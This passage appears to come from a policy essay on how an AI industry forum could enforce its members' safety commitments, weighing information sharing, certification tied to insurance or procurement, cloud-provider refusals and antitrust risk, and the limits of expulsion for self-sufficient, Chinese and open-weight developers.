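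Membership brings few benefits that a developer would miss. The forum publishes much of its technical guidance, so a former member could keep reading it, as the banks could after leaving their alliance. In 2025 the members also agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Only members get this benefit, but withholding it from an expelled developer would put everyone else at risk. For example, if members discovered a trick that makes models explain how to grow a dangerous virus, not telling the developer would leave its model unprotected.

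A useful penalty would fall only on the company that broke its commitment. The group could issue certificates to its members and withdraw them from any that fail an inspection. Insurers could offer lower premiums to certified companies, or governments could require the certificate from their suppliers. Nuclear operators depended on their institute partly because their insurer required membership. The European code already offers a similar benefit by giving companies an easier way to show compliance.

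Control over computing power would give a group far more leverage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the data centres on which many other developers rely, and could in principle refuse to serve a developer that had lost its certificate. They also compete with those developers, so a joint refusal would invite the antitrust claim that *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* left open.

Developers that need the certificate least are the most likely to stay outside. A company with its own data centres and a large existing audience, such as Meta, can withstand considerable exclusion, although Meta did join the forum. Chinese developers have a large home market and little prospect of American government contracts. Expulsion is even less effective against developers that release their weights for anyone to download, because it doesn't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Governments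 could still put pressure on them through their users, for example by requiring hospitals and banks to use only certified models.
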